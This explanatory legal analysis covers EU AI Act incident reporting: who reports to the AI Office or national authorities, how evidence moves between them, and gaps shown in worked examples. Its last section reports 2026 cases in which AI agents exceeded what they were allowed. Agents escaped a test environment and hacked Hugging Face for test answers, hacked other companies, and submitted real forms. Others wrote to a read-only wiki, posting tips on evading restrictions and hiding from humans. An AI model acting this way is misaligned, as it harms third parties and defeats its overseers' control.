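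- systems based on a general-purpose model, if the same provider or companies in the same "undertaking" developed both the system and the model
- systems that are, or are integrated into, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU.

In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can include several companies under common control. If the term has the same meaning here, a developer cannot change its supervisor by moving its hiring tool into a subsidiary. A start-up in which the developer holds a 10% stake is probably a separate undertaking. Joint ventures will be harder to classify.

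The first group is not limited to systemic-risk models. A company that builds an exam-scoring tool on its own small general-purpose model would report incidents to the AI Office, even though it has no obligations under Article 55. If it had trained a narrow model that can only score exams, it would report to national authorities.

The European Union gives its reasons in recitals 31 to 33 of the amending law. The Commission already has exclusive power over general-purpose models, so giving it power over the systems built on them should make supervision more coherent. It also already supervises very large platforms under the DSA, and failures by these platforms can harm society on a large scale because of their reach. For all these systems, the AI Office has the same role as a national market surveillance authority, so it needs the same powers, including the power to carry out inspections and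 impose fines.

### The exceptions

Four exceptions return systems in the first group to national authorities. The European Commission's *Article 74* page shows which authority is normally responsible:

| Exception | National supervisor |
|---|---|
| AI related to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | The authority for that product |
| Critical infrastructure (Annex III, point 2) | The market surveillance authority the country has designated |
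| Systems provided by law-enforcement or border authorities, or by financial institutions | For police and border uses, the data-protection authority or a similarly independent body; for financial services, the financial supervisor |
| Administration of justice (part of Annex III, point 8) | The data-protection authority or a similarly independent body |

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) contained only the exception for Annex I products. The legislators added the other three, mainly to keep supervision with authorities that already know the sector.

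The third exception covers only systems that these bodies provide themselves, not systems they buy. Few police forces will train a general-purpose model. If a model developer sells police a tool for assessing evidence, built on its own model, the exception does not apply and the developer reports to the AI Office. A developer that sells banks credit-scoring software built on its own model also reports to the AI Office. But a bank that builds a credit scorer on its own general-purpose model would report to its financial supervisor.

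This exception is also clumsily worded. It applies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", a paragraph that concerns only financial institutions. Read literally, that condition would leave police and border authorities with no exception, so the condition presumably applies only to financial institutions.

None of the four exceptions applies to the second group, so a high-risk system inside a very large platform stays with the AI Office even if it is a medical device. Under a separate rule, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees systems that EU institutions provide or use.

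### How Article 75(1a) redirects the report

Under Article 75(1a), providers of high-risk systems in either group report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of national authorities. Article 73(2) to (9) still applies, with the necessary changes, so the deadlines and the rules on incomplete reports and evidence stay the same. The AI Office takes over the national authority's duties, so it must take appropriate measures within seven days and inform the fundamental-rights authorities about infringements under point (c).

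The main practical benefit for providers is that they deal with the AI Office alone instead of an authority in every country where the harm occurred. The AI Office then passes the information to the authority in the provider's home country.

Article 75(1a) does not carry over Article 73(10), which limits reports about medical devices to infringements of fundamental rights. This rarely matters, because the first exception leaves most medical devices outside the AI Office's authority. But the legislators probably overlooked the case of a symptom checker that counts as a medical device and is part of a very large platform. Its provider may have to report deaths and injuries twice, once under medical-device law and once to the AI Office.

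The AI Office supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking as the provider. An employer that buys a developer's hiring tool stays under national supervision, and Article 75(1a) redirects only providers' reports. The employer should therefore still inform its national authority of a serious incident, and that authority may learn of it before the AI Office does. If the employer cannot reach the developer and has to report in its place, the Act does not make clear who should receive that report. The national authority is probably the right recipient, and sending a copy to the AI Office would do no harm.

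Article 75(1a), like Article 73, has no practical effect yet. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to national governments, supports this reading, although it uses a different article as its example. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, advises affected providers to adapt their notification procedures, and they have until December 2027 to do so.

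### Two reports to the same office

A developer that makes both the system and the model now reports to one recipient but still has two reporting duties. If its hiring tool discriminates in several countries and this counts as a widespread infringement, the report about the system is due within two days, while the report about the model is due within 15 days under the Code of Practice. The system report does not satisfy the duty to report on the model, and a model report filed on day 12 would miss the two-day deadline for the system.

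The contents of the two reports also differ, and the Act neither provides for nor forbids a combined report. The safest course is to file two documents that refer to each other, both by the earlier deadline if the facts are available.

The duties also remain separate when a national authority supervises the system. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026) makes this distinction for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under supervision. National authorities may test how a model behaves as part of a system, but may not assess whether the model's provider complies with the rules for models. It makes sense to apply the same division after an incident.

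### Four cases

A provider that knows its high-risk system has had a serious incident can find the recipient with three questions:

1. Is the system a very large online platform or search engine, or integrated into one? If so, report to the AI Office.
2. If not, did the provider or a company in the same undertaking also develop the general-purpose model? If not, report to the national authorities.
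3. If so, does one of the four exceptions apply? If it does, report to the national authorities. Otherwise, report to the AI Office.

Whatever the answers, the provider of a systemic-risk model that contributed to the harm reports to the AI Office under Article 55. The invented cases below are set in 2029, when all the rules apply, and each involves such a model.

Suppose a Dutch start-up sells employers in France and Spain a CV sorter that runs on an unrelated developer's model. An update to the model makes the sorter reject applicants with foreign-sounding names. The start-up reports this to the French and Spanish authorities under Article 73. The developer reports to the AI Office under Article 55 once it learns that its model was involved, which it may well learn from the start-up.

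**A model developer's own hiring tool.** The same update causes the same rejections, but this time the model's developer also sells the CV sorter. The developer files two reports with the AI Office, one under Article 75(1a) and one under Article 55. If a subsidiary provides the CV sorter, the subsidiary files the Article 75(1a) report and the parent company files the Article 55 report.

**A developer's own system in a medical device.** A developer builds the skin-cancer tool from the earlier example on its own model. The tool works badly on dark skin, and several patients die after late diagnoses. The exception for Annex I products applies, so national authorities still supervise the system. As before, the developer reports the deaths under medical-device law and reports any infringement of EU equality law under Article 73 to the authority each country has chosen. It also reports to the AI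 Office under Article 55. This report has to cover the deaths, because the limit on reporting for medical devices applies only to Article 73.

In a separate bill, the Commission has proposed moving medical devices to the part of Annex I where Article 73 does not apply directly. That would remove the AI Act's reporting requirement for the system but not for the model.

**A high-risk function inside a very large platform.** A professional network with 60 million users in the EU, which the Commission has designated as a very large online platform, offers recruiters a tool that ranks its members for vacancies. The network built the tool on another company's model, and the tool ranks women lower. Because the network is a designated platform, it reports to the AI Office under Article 75(1a) regardless of who made the model. The model's developer also reports to the AI Office, under Article 55.

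If the network had bought the ranking tool from a start-up, the start-up would be the provider and would have to report to the AI Office. The start-up would report to national authorities for copies of the same tool that it sells directly to employers. If a fault affected both the network's copy and the employers' copies, the start-up would have to make both kinds of report.

The recipient can also change during a product's life. If the model developer in the first case buys the start-up, the start-up's next report goes to the AI Office. If a developer replaces its own model with a competitor's, its reports go to the national authority instead of the AI Office. Article 75 does not specify the recipient when a product sends each request to whichever of several models suits it best and only one of them is the provider's own. It also does not specify whether a report to the wrong authority meets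 the deadline, so a provider in doubt should report to both.

### Is centralised supervision a good idea?

The best argument for centralising is the AI Office's expertise. To find out why a hiring tool started rejecting certain names, an authority may have to understand how the model changed, and the AI Office already supervises the model. It can also compare the two reports, whereas the ordinary rule leaves the details of the harm with a national authority and the evidence about the model with the AI Office. The Commission's FAQ describes the aim as less fragmented governance for developers.

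But this benefit applies only when one company made both the model and the system, or when the system is inside a very large platform. Coordination is hardest in the start-up's case, because two companies hold the evidence and several authorities receive the reports, and the amendments don't change that. Even for platforms with a single supervisor, recital 32 allows the Commission to use information obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees.

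Centralising may also be cheaper. The Commission estimated in 2025 that it would need 53 full-time staff for its new tasks, while national authorities would together need 117 to supervise the same systems. The Commission made this estimate to support its own proposal, and the legislators later changed which systems the AI Office would supervise. Still, it is plausible that one team would need fewer specialists than 27 national teams.

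The main objection is that the AI Office is further from the people harmed. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page calls individual complaints essential to enforcement. An applicant in Porto will find it easier to complain to a Portuguese authority that knows the local labour market. The AI Office can also act on complaints, and national authorities must help it with inspections. The distance is therefore a practical problem rather than a legal barrier, but it is enough to deter many people from complaining.

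A related worry is that nobody will act if the AI Office does not. According to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the EU's data-protection bodies warned that the proposal might not let national authorities step in. The final law only partly addresses this concern. A national authority with good reason to suspect an infringement can ask the AI Office to assess it. The AI Office then has up to four months to state whether it will use its powers, and during that time a hiring tool, for example, could keep rejecting people. The AI Office can decline if it gives reasons, and the case does not then return to the national authority.

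The AI Office's resources are the most serious concern. Of the 53 staff the Commission planned for, 15 would move from other work and 38 would fill new posts, and they also had to cover an EU-level sandbox. The amended Act requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money still depends on the annual budget. The seven-day limit for taking measures applies however many reports arrive. If several large developers sell hiring, education and credit-scoring tools across the EU, a small team could easily fall behind.

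Critics can also question the AI Office's independence, because it is part of the Commission, which wants to make Europe an "AI continent". The Commission told national governments that the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one, and so does not have to meet the same independence requirements. That may be legally correct, but it would do little to reassure someone who thinks the Commission is protecting a European developer.

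## How evidence passes between national authorities and the AI Office

Evidence about AI incidents moves mostly from national authorities to the Commission. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, but no article expressly requires the AI Office to send them the reports it receives about models. A national authority that needs evidence about a model has to ask for it and give reasons. The AI Office can therefore see reports about both models and systems, while national authorities normally see only those about systems.

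This arrangement makes sense for tracing a faulty model, because hundreds of products in many countries can run on the same model and somebody has to compare them. It is less helpful to a national authority, which has seven days to act on a report and may not know whether the fault is in the product or the model. No evidence will pass through the routes that start with a report about a high-risk system until December 2027 at the earliest.

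### From national authorities to the Commission

Article 73(11) requires national authorities to notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately and without being asked, even if they consider the case closed.

The EU AI Act requires national authorities to send a notification, but not a copy of the provider's report. The notification follows Article 20 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, which governs the rapid alert system for dangerous products, now called Safety Gate. Authorities using it have to identify the product, its origin and its supply chain, and describe the risk. The language model inside a CV sorter is plausibly part of the sorter's supply chain, so an authority that knows which model it is should name it.

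The alert system is poorly suited to AI incidents. Countries use it to warn each other about measures against products such as toys that choke children or chargers that catch fire. It was not designed for a notice that a CV-screening tool may have rejected 50 people because of their surnames, sent before the authority has decided what to do. The Commission's draft guidance repeats the duty to notify but does not explain how to use the alert system for such cases.

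Some incidents may never reach the AI Office this way. Under the draft, the provider of an AI system for an electricity grid might report a destroyed transformer only under the NIS2 Directive or the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. If the authority that receives the report has no role under the AI Act, Article 73(11) does not bind it. Article 74(10) requires countries to facilitate coordination between their authorities but does not specify what evidence those authorities must exchange. The gap is smaller in banking, where the financial supervisor is normally also the market surveillance authority for AI. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, supervisors of banks in the euro area's joint supervision system should also pass relevant findings to the European Central Bank.

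Other countries usually learn of a problem later than the Commission does. If a market surveillance authority evaluates a system, finds that it breaks the rules and believes the problem extends beyond its borders, Article 79(3) requires it to inform the Commission and the other member states. This duty starts when the authority has the results of its evaluation, which may be months after the incident. Authorities and the Commission can also propose joint investigations, coordinated with the AI Office's help, into types of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more countries.

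Article 75(2) sets a separate rule for general-purpose systems, such as a chatbot that employers can use directly to rank CVs. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the Act, it must work with the AI Office to evaluate it and inform the other national authorities. Since July 2026, this rule has mattered mainly for chatbots that run on another company's model, because the AI Office alone now supervises most chatbots that run on their provider's own model.

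### To equality bodies and other fundamental-rights authorities

When a market surveillance authority receives a report under point (c), Article 73(7) requires it to inform the fundamental-rights authorities. This step is also automatic, but the authority may pass on very little information. The paragraph sets no deadline, and a two-line email would satisfy the duty to "inform". To get documents, the fundamental-rights authorities have to request them under Article 77.

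*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed Article 77 in July 2026. Previously, an equality body could request documentation directly from a company, but only about Annex III systems. It can now request any information created or maintained under the Act about any AI system, but it must send the request to the market surveillance authority. That authority must supply the information in a machine-readable format. If it does not have a document, it must get it from the provider or deployer where necessary, without undue delay.

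Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly, so they lose little from the change in countries that give them strong powers of investigation. Elsewhere, an equality body now depends on how quickly the market surveillance authority responds. However, that authority has more legal power over the company and may already have the file.

If the documents are not enough to establish whether somebody infringed fundamental rights, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of a high-risk system. This may be the most useful power in Article 77 for discrimination cases. The testers could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the results. But a test in September may not reproduce a fault from March if the developer has since updated the model, which is another reason to keep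 old versions.

Information should also pass in the other direction, because Article 77(1b) requires the two kinds of authority to exchange information where either needs it for effective supervision. Equality bodies receive complaints from the public, so they may hear about a problem before any provider reports it. But a rejected job applicant usually complains about the employer without knowing which software it used.

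Article 77 does not let equality bodies obtain reports about models directly. Their requests go to a market surveillance authority, and the AI Office does not act as one when it supervises models. An equality body that suspects a problem with a model would have to persuade its national authority to ask the AI Office for the reports.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office takes over the duty to inform these bodies. The amended Act does not specify which countries' bodies the Office should inform. The sensible choice is those in the countries where the harm occurred, since a Portuguese equality body can do far more for applicants in Porto than an Irish one can.

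### From the AI Office to national authorities

Article 55 requires model providers to report to national authorities only "as appropriate", which leaves the first decision to the provider. The European Commission's draft guidance repeats the phrase without explaining it. A reasonable interpretation is that a provider should report nationally when it knows which country the harm occurred in and the authority there could act, for example by stopping employers from using a tool. A provider that has already reported to the AI Office is unlikely to contact up to 27 more authorities on its own initiative.

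The AI Office may forward model reports itself, and it should do so when a model has caused harm through high-risk systems. But it is not required to, and it may not know which national authorities to tell. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, among other things, where the EU was affected, which suggests that the information it already had did not make this clear.

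Article 75(1a) is stricter for high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision. It requires the Office to "promptly transmit the relevant information" to the market surveillance authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated. If an American developer has its representative in Dublin and its hiring tool rejects applicants in Porto, the Office must send the information to the Irish authority.

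The home authority is the right one to inform if the AI Office needs help with an inspection at the company's offices. It also gets copies of the AI Office's information requests and advance notice of inspections. But the Portuguese authority has more reason to want the incident report, because the employers using the tool are in Portugal and it still supervises them.

The Portuguese authority can still learn of the incident in other ways. The employer must report a serious incident to it, and the Portuguese equality body may forward what it receives. If the AI Office plans to restrict or withdraw the tool in Portugal, it must first notify the authority there. Information from experts and auditors whom the AI Office appoints to monitor a system must go to the "relevant" national authorities, which could include Portugal's. It would still be simpler for the AI Office to send a copy of every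 report to the countries where the harm occurred, and Article 75(1a) does not prevent this.

National authorities also hear about incidents at meetings. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, may evaluate and review incident reporting. According to Uuk, its members compared their experiences of market surveillance on 18 November 2026. Two days earlier, the AI Office had presented an overview of technological developments, including incidents, to the Advisory Forum, a group of outside stakeholders. These meetings help authorities follow general trends, but an authority investigating a CV sorter needs the evidence about that system's model.

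### Asking for evidence about a model

Article 75(3) lets a national authority get model evidence from the AI Office, but only as a last resort. The authority must be investigating a high-risk system and be unable to finish because it lacks information about the general-purpose model. It must also have made "all appropriate efforts" to obtain that information, which presumably means asking both the start-up and the model's developer. It can then send the AI Office a reasoned request, which the Office must answer without delay and within 30 days.

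The AI Office must supply whatever information it considers relevant to whether the high-risk system complies with the Act. If it reads "relevant" narrowly, it might leave out evidence that the same model failed in a dozen other hiring tools, although that evidence would be very useful to the authority. The AI Office should read the term broadly, because whether a fault came from the model affects which corrective measures will work.

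The timetable is also too slow for the authority's own deadline. If the French authority receives a report on 2 April 2029, it must take appropriate measures by 9 April. But if it spends April trying to get an explanation from the developer and turns to the AI Office on 2 May, the evidence may not arrive until 1 June. The authority will therefore usually have to base its first measures on evidence about the system alone. That is enough to tell employers to stop using a CV sorter, but often not enough to judge whether the start-up's fix will still work after the next model update.

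If the AI Office does not have the information either, Article 88(2) lets national authorities ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers, where this is necessary and proportionate. These include the power to demand documents. Authorities that lack the expertise to interpret what they receive can call on experts from the Act's scientific panel, and may have to pay a fee.

### Asking the AI Office to act

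For systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, a national authority can only ask the AI Office to act under Article 75(2a), and may wait up to four months for an answer. The request goes through the country's single point of contact. It must name the company, describe the facts, identify the rules the company allegedly broke and explain the grounds for suspicion.

A country where people were harmed may struggle to meet these requirements. It needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for its suspicion, but it has no right to the provider's incident report unless it is the provider's home country. Otherwise, it would have to build its case from the employer's notice and complaints.

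Article 75a(2) contains a second version of the same request that is much easier to use, because a national authority needs only "reason to suspect" non-compliance and does not have to list the facts and provisions. But the paragraph sets no deadline for a reply. An authority with little evidence could send the simpler request first, then the formal one if it gets no reply.

Neither request gives the national authority a right to the evidence. If the AI Office decides to act on a formal request, it must periodically report major developments and the outcome to the single point of contact, but "without disclosing any confidential information". The Portuguese authority would learn that the AI Office had opened a case, but might never find out why the tool failed.

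### Limits on sharing

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, ongoing investigations and public security. It restricts what authorities can tell outsiders much more than what they can tell each other, because Article 78(4) preserves their rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. The AI Office therefore cannot refuse a justified French request simply because the developer regards its training methods as secret. It can send the information, and the French authority must keep it confidential.

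The start-up is in a worse position, because the AI Office may know that a model update caused the rejections but be unable to show the start-up the developer's analysis. The Office could at least warn the firms that use the model, since saying that version 4.2 penalises foreign-sounding names would not reveal a trade secret.

Article 78(2) requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. This protects applicants' personal data, but it makes patterns that emerge over years harder to find. If the Spanish authority closes a small case in 2029 and deletes the file, nobody can compare it with a similar case in 2031. Authorities could reduce the problem by keeping a short summary of the system, model, version and type of error, without personal data.

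The rules are stricter for police, border and asylum authorities. The exchange excludes their sensitive operational data, and in some cases authorities must consult the originating authority and the deployer before disclosing information they receive. Patterns in biometric identification or visa assessment will therefore be harder to detect than patterns in hiring.

The AI Office may use information it collects with its powers over systems, such as documents seized in an inspection, "only for the purpose of this Regulation" (Article 75a(8)). This limit does not appear to cover incident reports, which providers file under Article 75(1a). It is unclear whether an equality body could use the inspection documents in a discrimination case, since it would be enforcing a different law. The better view is that it could, because the AI Act itself gives equality bodies access to documents so that they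 can do their work, although a company facing a large claim would probably dispute this.

For very large platforms, the consent rule in recital 32 of the amending law also limits the reuse of information obtained under the Digital Services Act. Yet the same recital describes the platform's risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act as the "first point of entry" for assessing its AI systems. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the AI Office is supposed to start with documents that it may not be able to use for enforcement unless the platform agrees. The amended articles do not repeat the consent rule, so its exact force is uncertain.

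### Evidence between companies

The companies involved can often exchange evidence faster than the authorities can. Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give firms that build on it up-to-date documentation of what the model can and cannot do. Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to answering requests for further information within 14 days, except in special circumstances. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model poses systemic risk.

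The documentation a developer gives its customers describes the model in general and does not have to list incidents. But if the developer discovers that an update penalises certain names, a firm building a CV sorter surely needs to know about that limitation. The developer would struggle to justify reporting the bias to the AI Office but leaving it out of the documentation.

The written agreement between a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers, which Article 25(4) requires, can cover more. The July 2026 amendments added AI models to the list of supplies it covers and made breaches subject to fines. For a CV sorter, the agreement should cover at least:

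- advance notice of model updates, with version numbers
- access to earlier versions after an incident
- a contact who can answer technical questions within a day or two
- prompt notice when the developer learns of a fault that could affect hiring.

Such an agreement is hard to arrange for a model that anyone can download. The exemption for open-source suppliers does not cover general-purpose models, so the developer formally needs an agreement with firms it may never have heard of. A standard licence could contain the necessary terms, but the developer still would not know whom to warn.

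A different rule applies when someone turns an ordinary AI product into a high-risk one. For example, a recruitment agency that adapts a general chatbot to rank CVs becomes the provider. Under the amended Article 25(2), the chatbot's maker must tell the agency about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. The maker does not have these duties if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. Many makers will probably add such a statement to their terms.

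Suppliers owe all these duties to their customers, so a start-up that traces discrimination to a model update does not have to tell the developer. The AI Office can recommend voluntary terms for these agreements, and could include a clause requiring both sides to report faults to each other.

### One bad update in 40 hiring tools

The weak points are easiest to see when one model causes many small harms. Suppose 40 firms in 15 countries each sell a CV sorter that runs on the same systemic-risk model. The model's developer owns none of these firms. In March 2029, an update makes the model mark down applicants with foreign-sounding names. Each sorter wrongly rejects about 50 people, or about 2,000 in total, before its provider changes the settings for an unrelated reason.

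Most of the evidence is lost at the firms. Many will not notice 50 extra rejections spread over dozens of employers. Those that do may decide that 50 people are not the "large scale" that the Commission's draft requires. Each firm applies the threshold to its own product, so 2,000 rejections can produce no report. Suppose that six firms report anyway, two in France and the others in four different countries.

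The French authority might notice that two unrelated products failed in the same month. The other four national authorities have one report each and will probably assume the firm made a mistake. They inform their equality bodies, which may have received complaints but are unlikely to connect them to a model.

**The Commission** receives all six notifications under Article 73(11), so it is the first body that can see the pattern, but someone there still has to look for it. A simple search would find the match if the notifications name the model and its version. Without those details, the Commission could easily treat six differently named products as separate problems.

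A call from one start-up could be enough for the developer to find the cause, because the developer can compare the model before and after the update. It would then have to decide whether to report under Article 55. If it did, the AI Office could match the report with the six notifications and discover that the problem is much larger than it appeared from any one of them.

The 34 firms that did not report now need a warning, which would help applicants more than any other step in the process. The AI Office can alert the national authorities or ask the developer to contact its customers, but no article specifically requires it to send this warning.

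If the developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would receive both reports and probably find the cause within days. But the authorities in the countries where applicants lost out would know less than they would in the start-ups' case.

### Is a shared database planned?

The Commission has given no sign that it plans a shared database of incidents, or a common number linking a report about a system to a report about its model. The draft guidance has a heading for the Commission's own role, but below it is only one unfinished line, which mentions an "Alert System". The final guidance may explain what this means.

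The Act creates an EU database where providers register Annex III high-risk systems. Article 71, which establishes it, does not refer to incidents or to the models that the systems run on. The high-risk reporting form has a field for the registration number, which can link several reports about the same CV sorter but not reports about 40 different sorters that share a model. Article 71 also does not cover high-risk systems in Annex I products, such as surgical robots.

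The reporting forms will make incidents easier to compare. The European Commission stated in its consultation that the high-risk template should harmonise the information that providers send to market surveillance authorities. However, consistent forms do not help an authority find a related report it does not know exists.

Two small changes would achieve much of the benefit of a full database, which would take years to build and raise difficult questions about access to trade secrets. The high-risk form could require providers to name the general-purpose model and its version, using the names on the list of systemic-risk models that the Commission must publish under Article 52(6). The AI Office could also give each confirmed model fault a reference number, which firms and national authorities could quote in their reports.

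### The routes compared

| From and to | What passes | Legal basis | What triggers it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National authority to Commission | Notice of every serious incident | Article 73(11) | Automatic | Immediately |
| Market surveillance authority to fundamental-rights authorities | Notice of a point (c) incident | Article 73(7) | Automatic | None stated |
| Market surveillance authority to fundamental-rights authorities | Documents and information | Article 77(1) and (1a) | Request | Without undue delay |
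| Market surveillance authority to Commission and other countries | Results of an evaluation | Article 79(3) | Automatic if the breach crosses borders | Without undue delay |
| Model provider to national authorities | Report about a model | Article 55(1)(c) | "As appropriate" | Without undue delay |
| AI Office to national authorities | Reports about models | No express duty | Discretion | None |
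| AI Office to the provider's home authority | Information about incidents involving systems it supervises | Article 75(1a) | Automatic | Promptly |
| AI Office to national authority | Evidence about a model | Article 75(3) | Request; the AI Office decides what is relevant | 30 days |
| AI Office to national authority | Answer on whether it will act against a system it supervises | Article 75(2a) | Request | 4 months |
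| Model developer to system provider | Documentation of capabilities and limitations | Article 53(1)(b) | Automatic, with more on request | 14 days for requests under the Code |
| Supplier to system provider | Information, access and assistance | Article 25(4) | Written agreement | As agreed |
| System provider to model developer | Notice that the model may be at fault | No duty in the Act | Contract or goodwill | As agreed, if at all |

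## The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026 as tests of the model duty

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during testing or training. These are the first well-known events to which the reporting duty in Article 55 might apply. They cannot show how Article 73 will work, because none of them involved a high-risk system.

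Any incident reports the companies filed are not public, so the evidence consists of company statements, remarks by Commission officials and press coverage. These sources contain little information about the most important dates, which are when each company learned what its models had done and when it filed a report, if it did. Both companies have signed the Code of Practice, so they have committed to its deadlines.

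### Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents responsible ran on two of its models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities in a closed environment. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

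Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them "bilaterally" before the incidents became public, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies were going to send more information, and the Commission would then decide whether to follow up more formally.

That sounds like an informal briefing, but OpenAI also seems to have filed a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published in September, states that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, also states that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. Neither gives a date.

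Under the Act alone, the difference between a briefing and a report may not matter much. Article 55 does not specify a form, so a phone call about what happened and what the company plans to do could arguably be enough. But it would rarely cover the seven points the Code requires in a first report.

The incident is a poor fit for the four harms in Article 3(49). Arnold and Llerena describe limited monetary harm and no physical injury. Nothing suggests an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The agents may have caused a GDPR infringement if they copied personal data, but they were looking for test answers.

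The incident fits much better under the Commission's guidelines and the Code, which also cover serious cybersecurity breaches. Agents that escape a closed environment and break into another company's servers have caused a serious breach in any ordinary sense. On that reading, the first report was due within five days of OpenAI learning that its models were involved. If OpenAI realised this only when Hugging Face made its announcement, the deadline was 21 July, the day OpenAI went public. The deadline was earlier if OpenAI had already noticed the agents, so outsiders cannot tell whether the report was on time.

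California, New York and Illinois also require developers to report certain AI incidents, but Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face breach arguably did not qualify. Three of the four categories in those laws require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. According to GovAI, California officials have since said that the incident fell below their state's threshold. Without the cybersecurity category, the breach might well have fallen outside the EU's rules too.

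### Anthropic's three companies

Anthropic announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials confirmed the next day that Anthropic had briefed them beforehand. They did not mention a formal report, and the Commission does not appear to have confirmed one since, though Anthropic may have filed one.

The legal analysis is much the same as for Hugging Face. Unless the intrusions did serious damage, none of the four harms occurred, but unauthorised access to three companies' systems probably counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. Anthropic would then have had five days to report after learning that its models were involved. The Code lets signatories add similar incidents to an earlier report, so Anthropic could have covered all three companies in one document, as long as it met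 the deadline for the first incident.

Anthropic disclosed a milder case in October. A model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form found the real form online and submitted it instead. Hoefer reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The State Department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the US government.

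Under Article 55, the visa applications were almost certainly not a serious incident. They caused no listed harm, and submitting a form through a website set up to receive it is hardly a breach. Their location in the United States would probably not have been a defence, though, because Article 55, unlike Article 73, does not mention location.

### The German wiki

In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a dormant German website about programming. Benton (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, reports that the agents had permission only to read the site but found a way to write to it. They left more than 18,000 posts sharing answers and advice on how to get around their restrictions and hide from humans. The Nightingale Collective, a research group, uncovered the posts.

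OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September. Its leadership had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI said it had treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, but had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident.

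Journalists disagree about whether OpenAI filed a report on the wiki. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which relies on Reuters, states that the report was about the wiki. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki.

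The accounts may differ because reporters asked Regnier about the wiki, he confirmed that a report from OpenAI existed, and the reporters drew different conclusions about its subject. His quoted remarks, including that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", fit either version. Euractiv's account has the advantage of being later and addressing the point directly. Still, the safest conclusion is that OpenAI filed a report on Hugging Face and may also have filed one on the wiki.

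Whether OpenAI had to report the wiki is just as uncertain. Hennis finds none of the four harms, which seems right: nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, no published account points to an infringement of fundamental rights, and a dormant wiki full of agents' messages falls well short of serious harm to property.

It is less clear whether the episode belongs in the cybersecurity category. The agents wrote to a site that they had permission only to read, which is a small breach. According to The Next Web, the episode does not fit cleanly into either the Code's five-day or fifteen-day category. The Code does not define "serious", so OpenAI could defend either of two readings. If the word refers only to the damage, the wiki does not qualify. If it also refers to what the breach shows about a company's control of its models, thousands of posts that include tips on evading that control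 do look serious.

The reporting deadline also depends on whether the wiki was a serious breach. If it was, OpenAI had five days to report from the moment it knew that its agents were responsible, and a company that had known for weeks would have missed the deadline unless it reported in August. If the wiki was only a near miss, no deadline applied, and OpenAI just had to take it into account in managing its risks. The Commission has refused to say when it received the report.

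### RubyGems

A fourth case surfaced a week later, on 11 September, when independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that the site stopped accepting new accounts for four days in mid-May and deleted over 500 malicious files. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site, but said they did so for harmless tasks and to gather public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

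The RubyGems incident is the only case in which the Commission has clearly confirmed that a report is missing. Its spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, goes further and writes that Brussels admitted OpenAI had failed to submit a report required under the Act. The remarks quoted by Euractiv establish only that there was no report, not that one was required. Euractiv also notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

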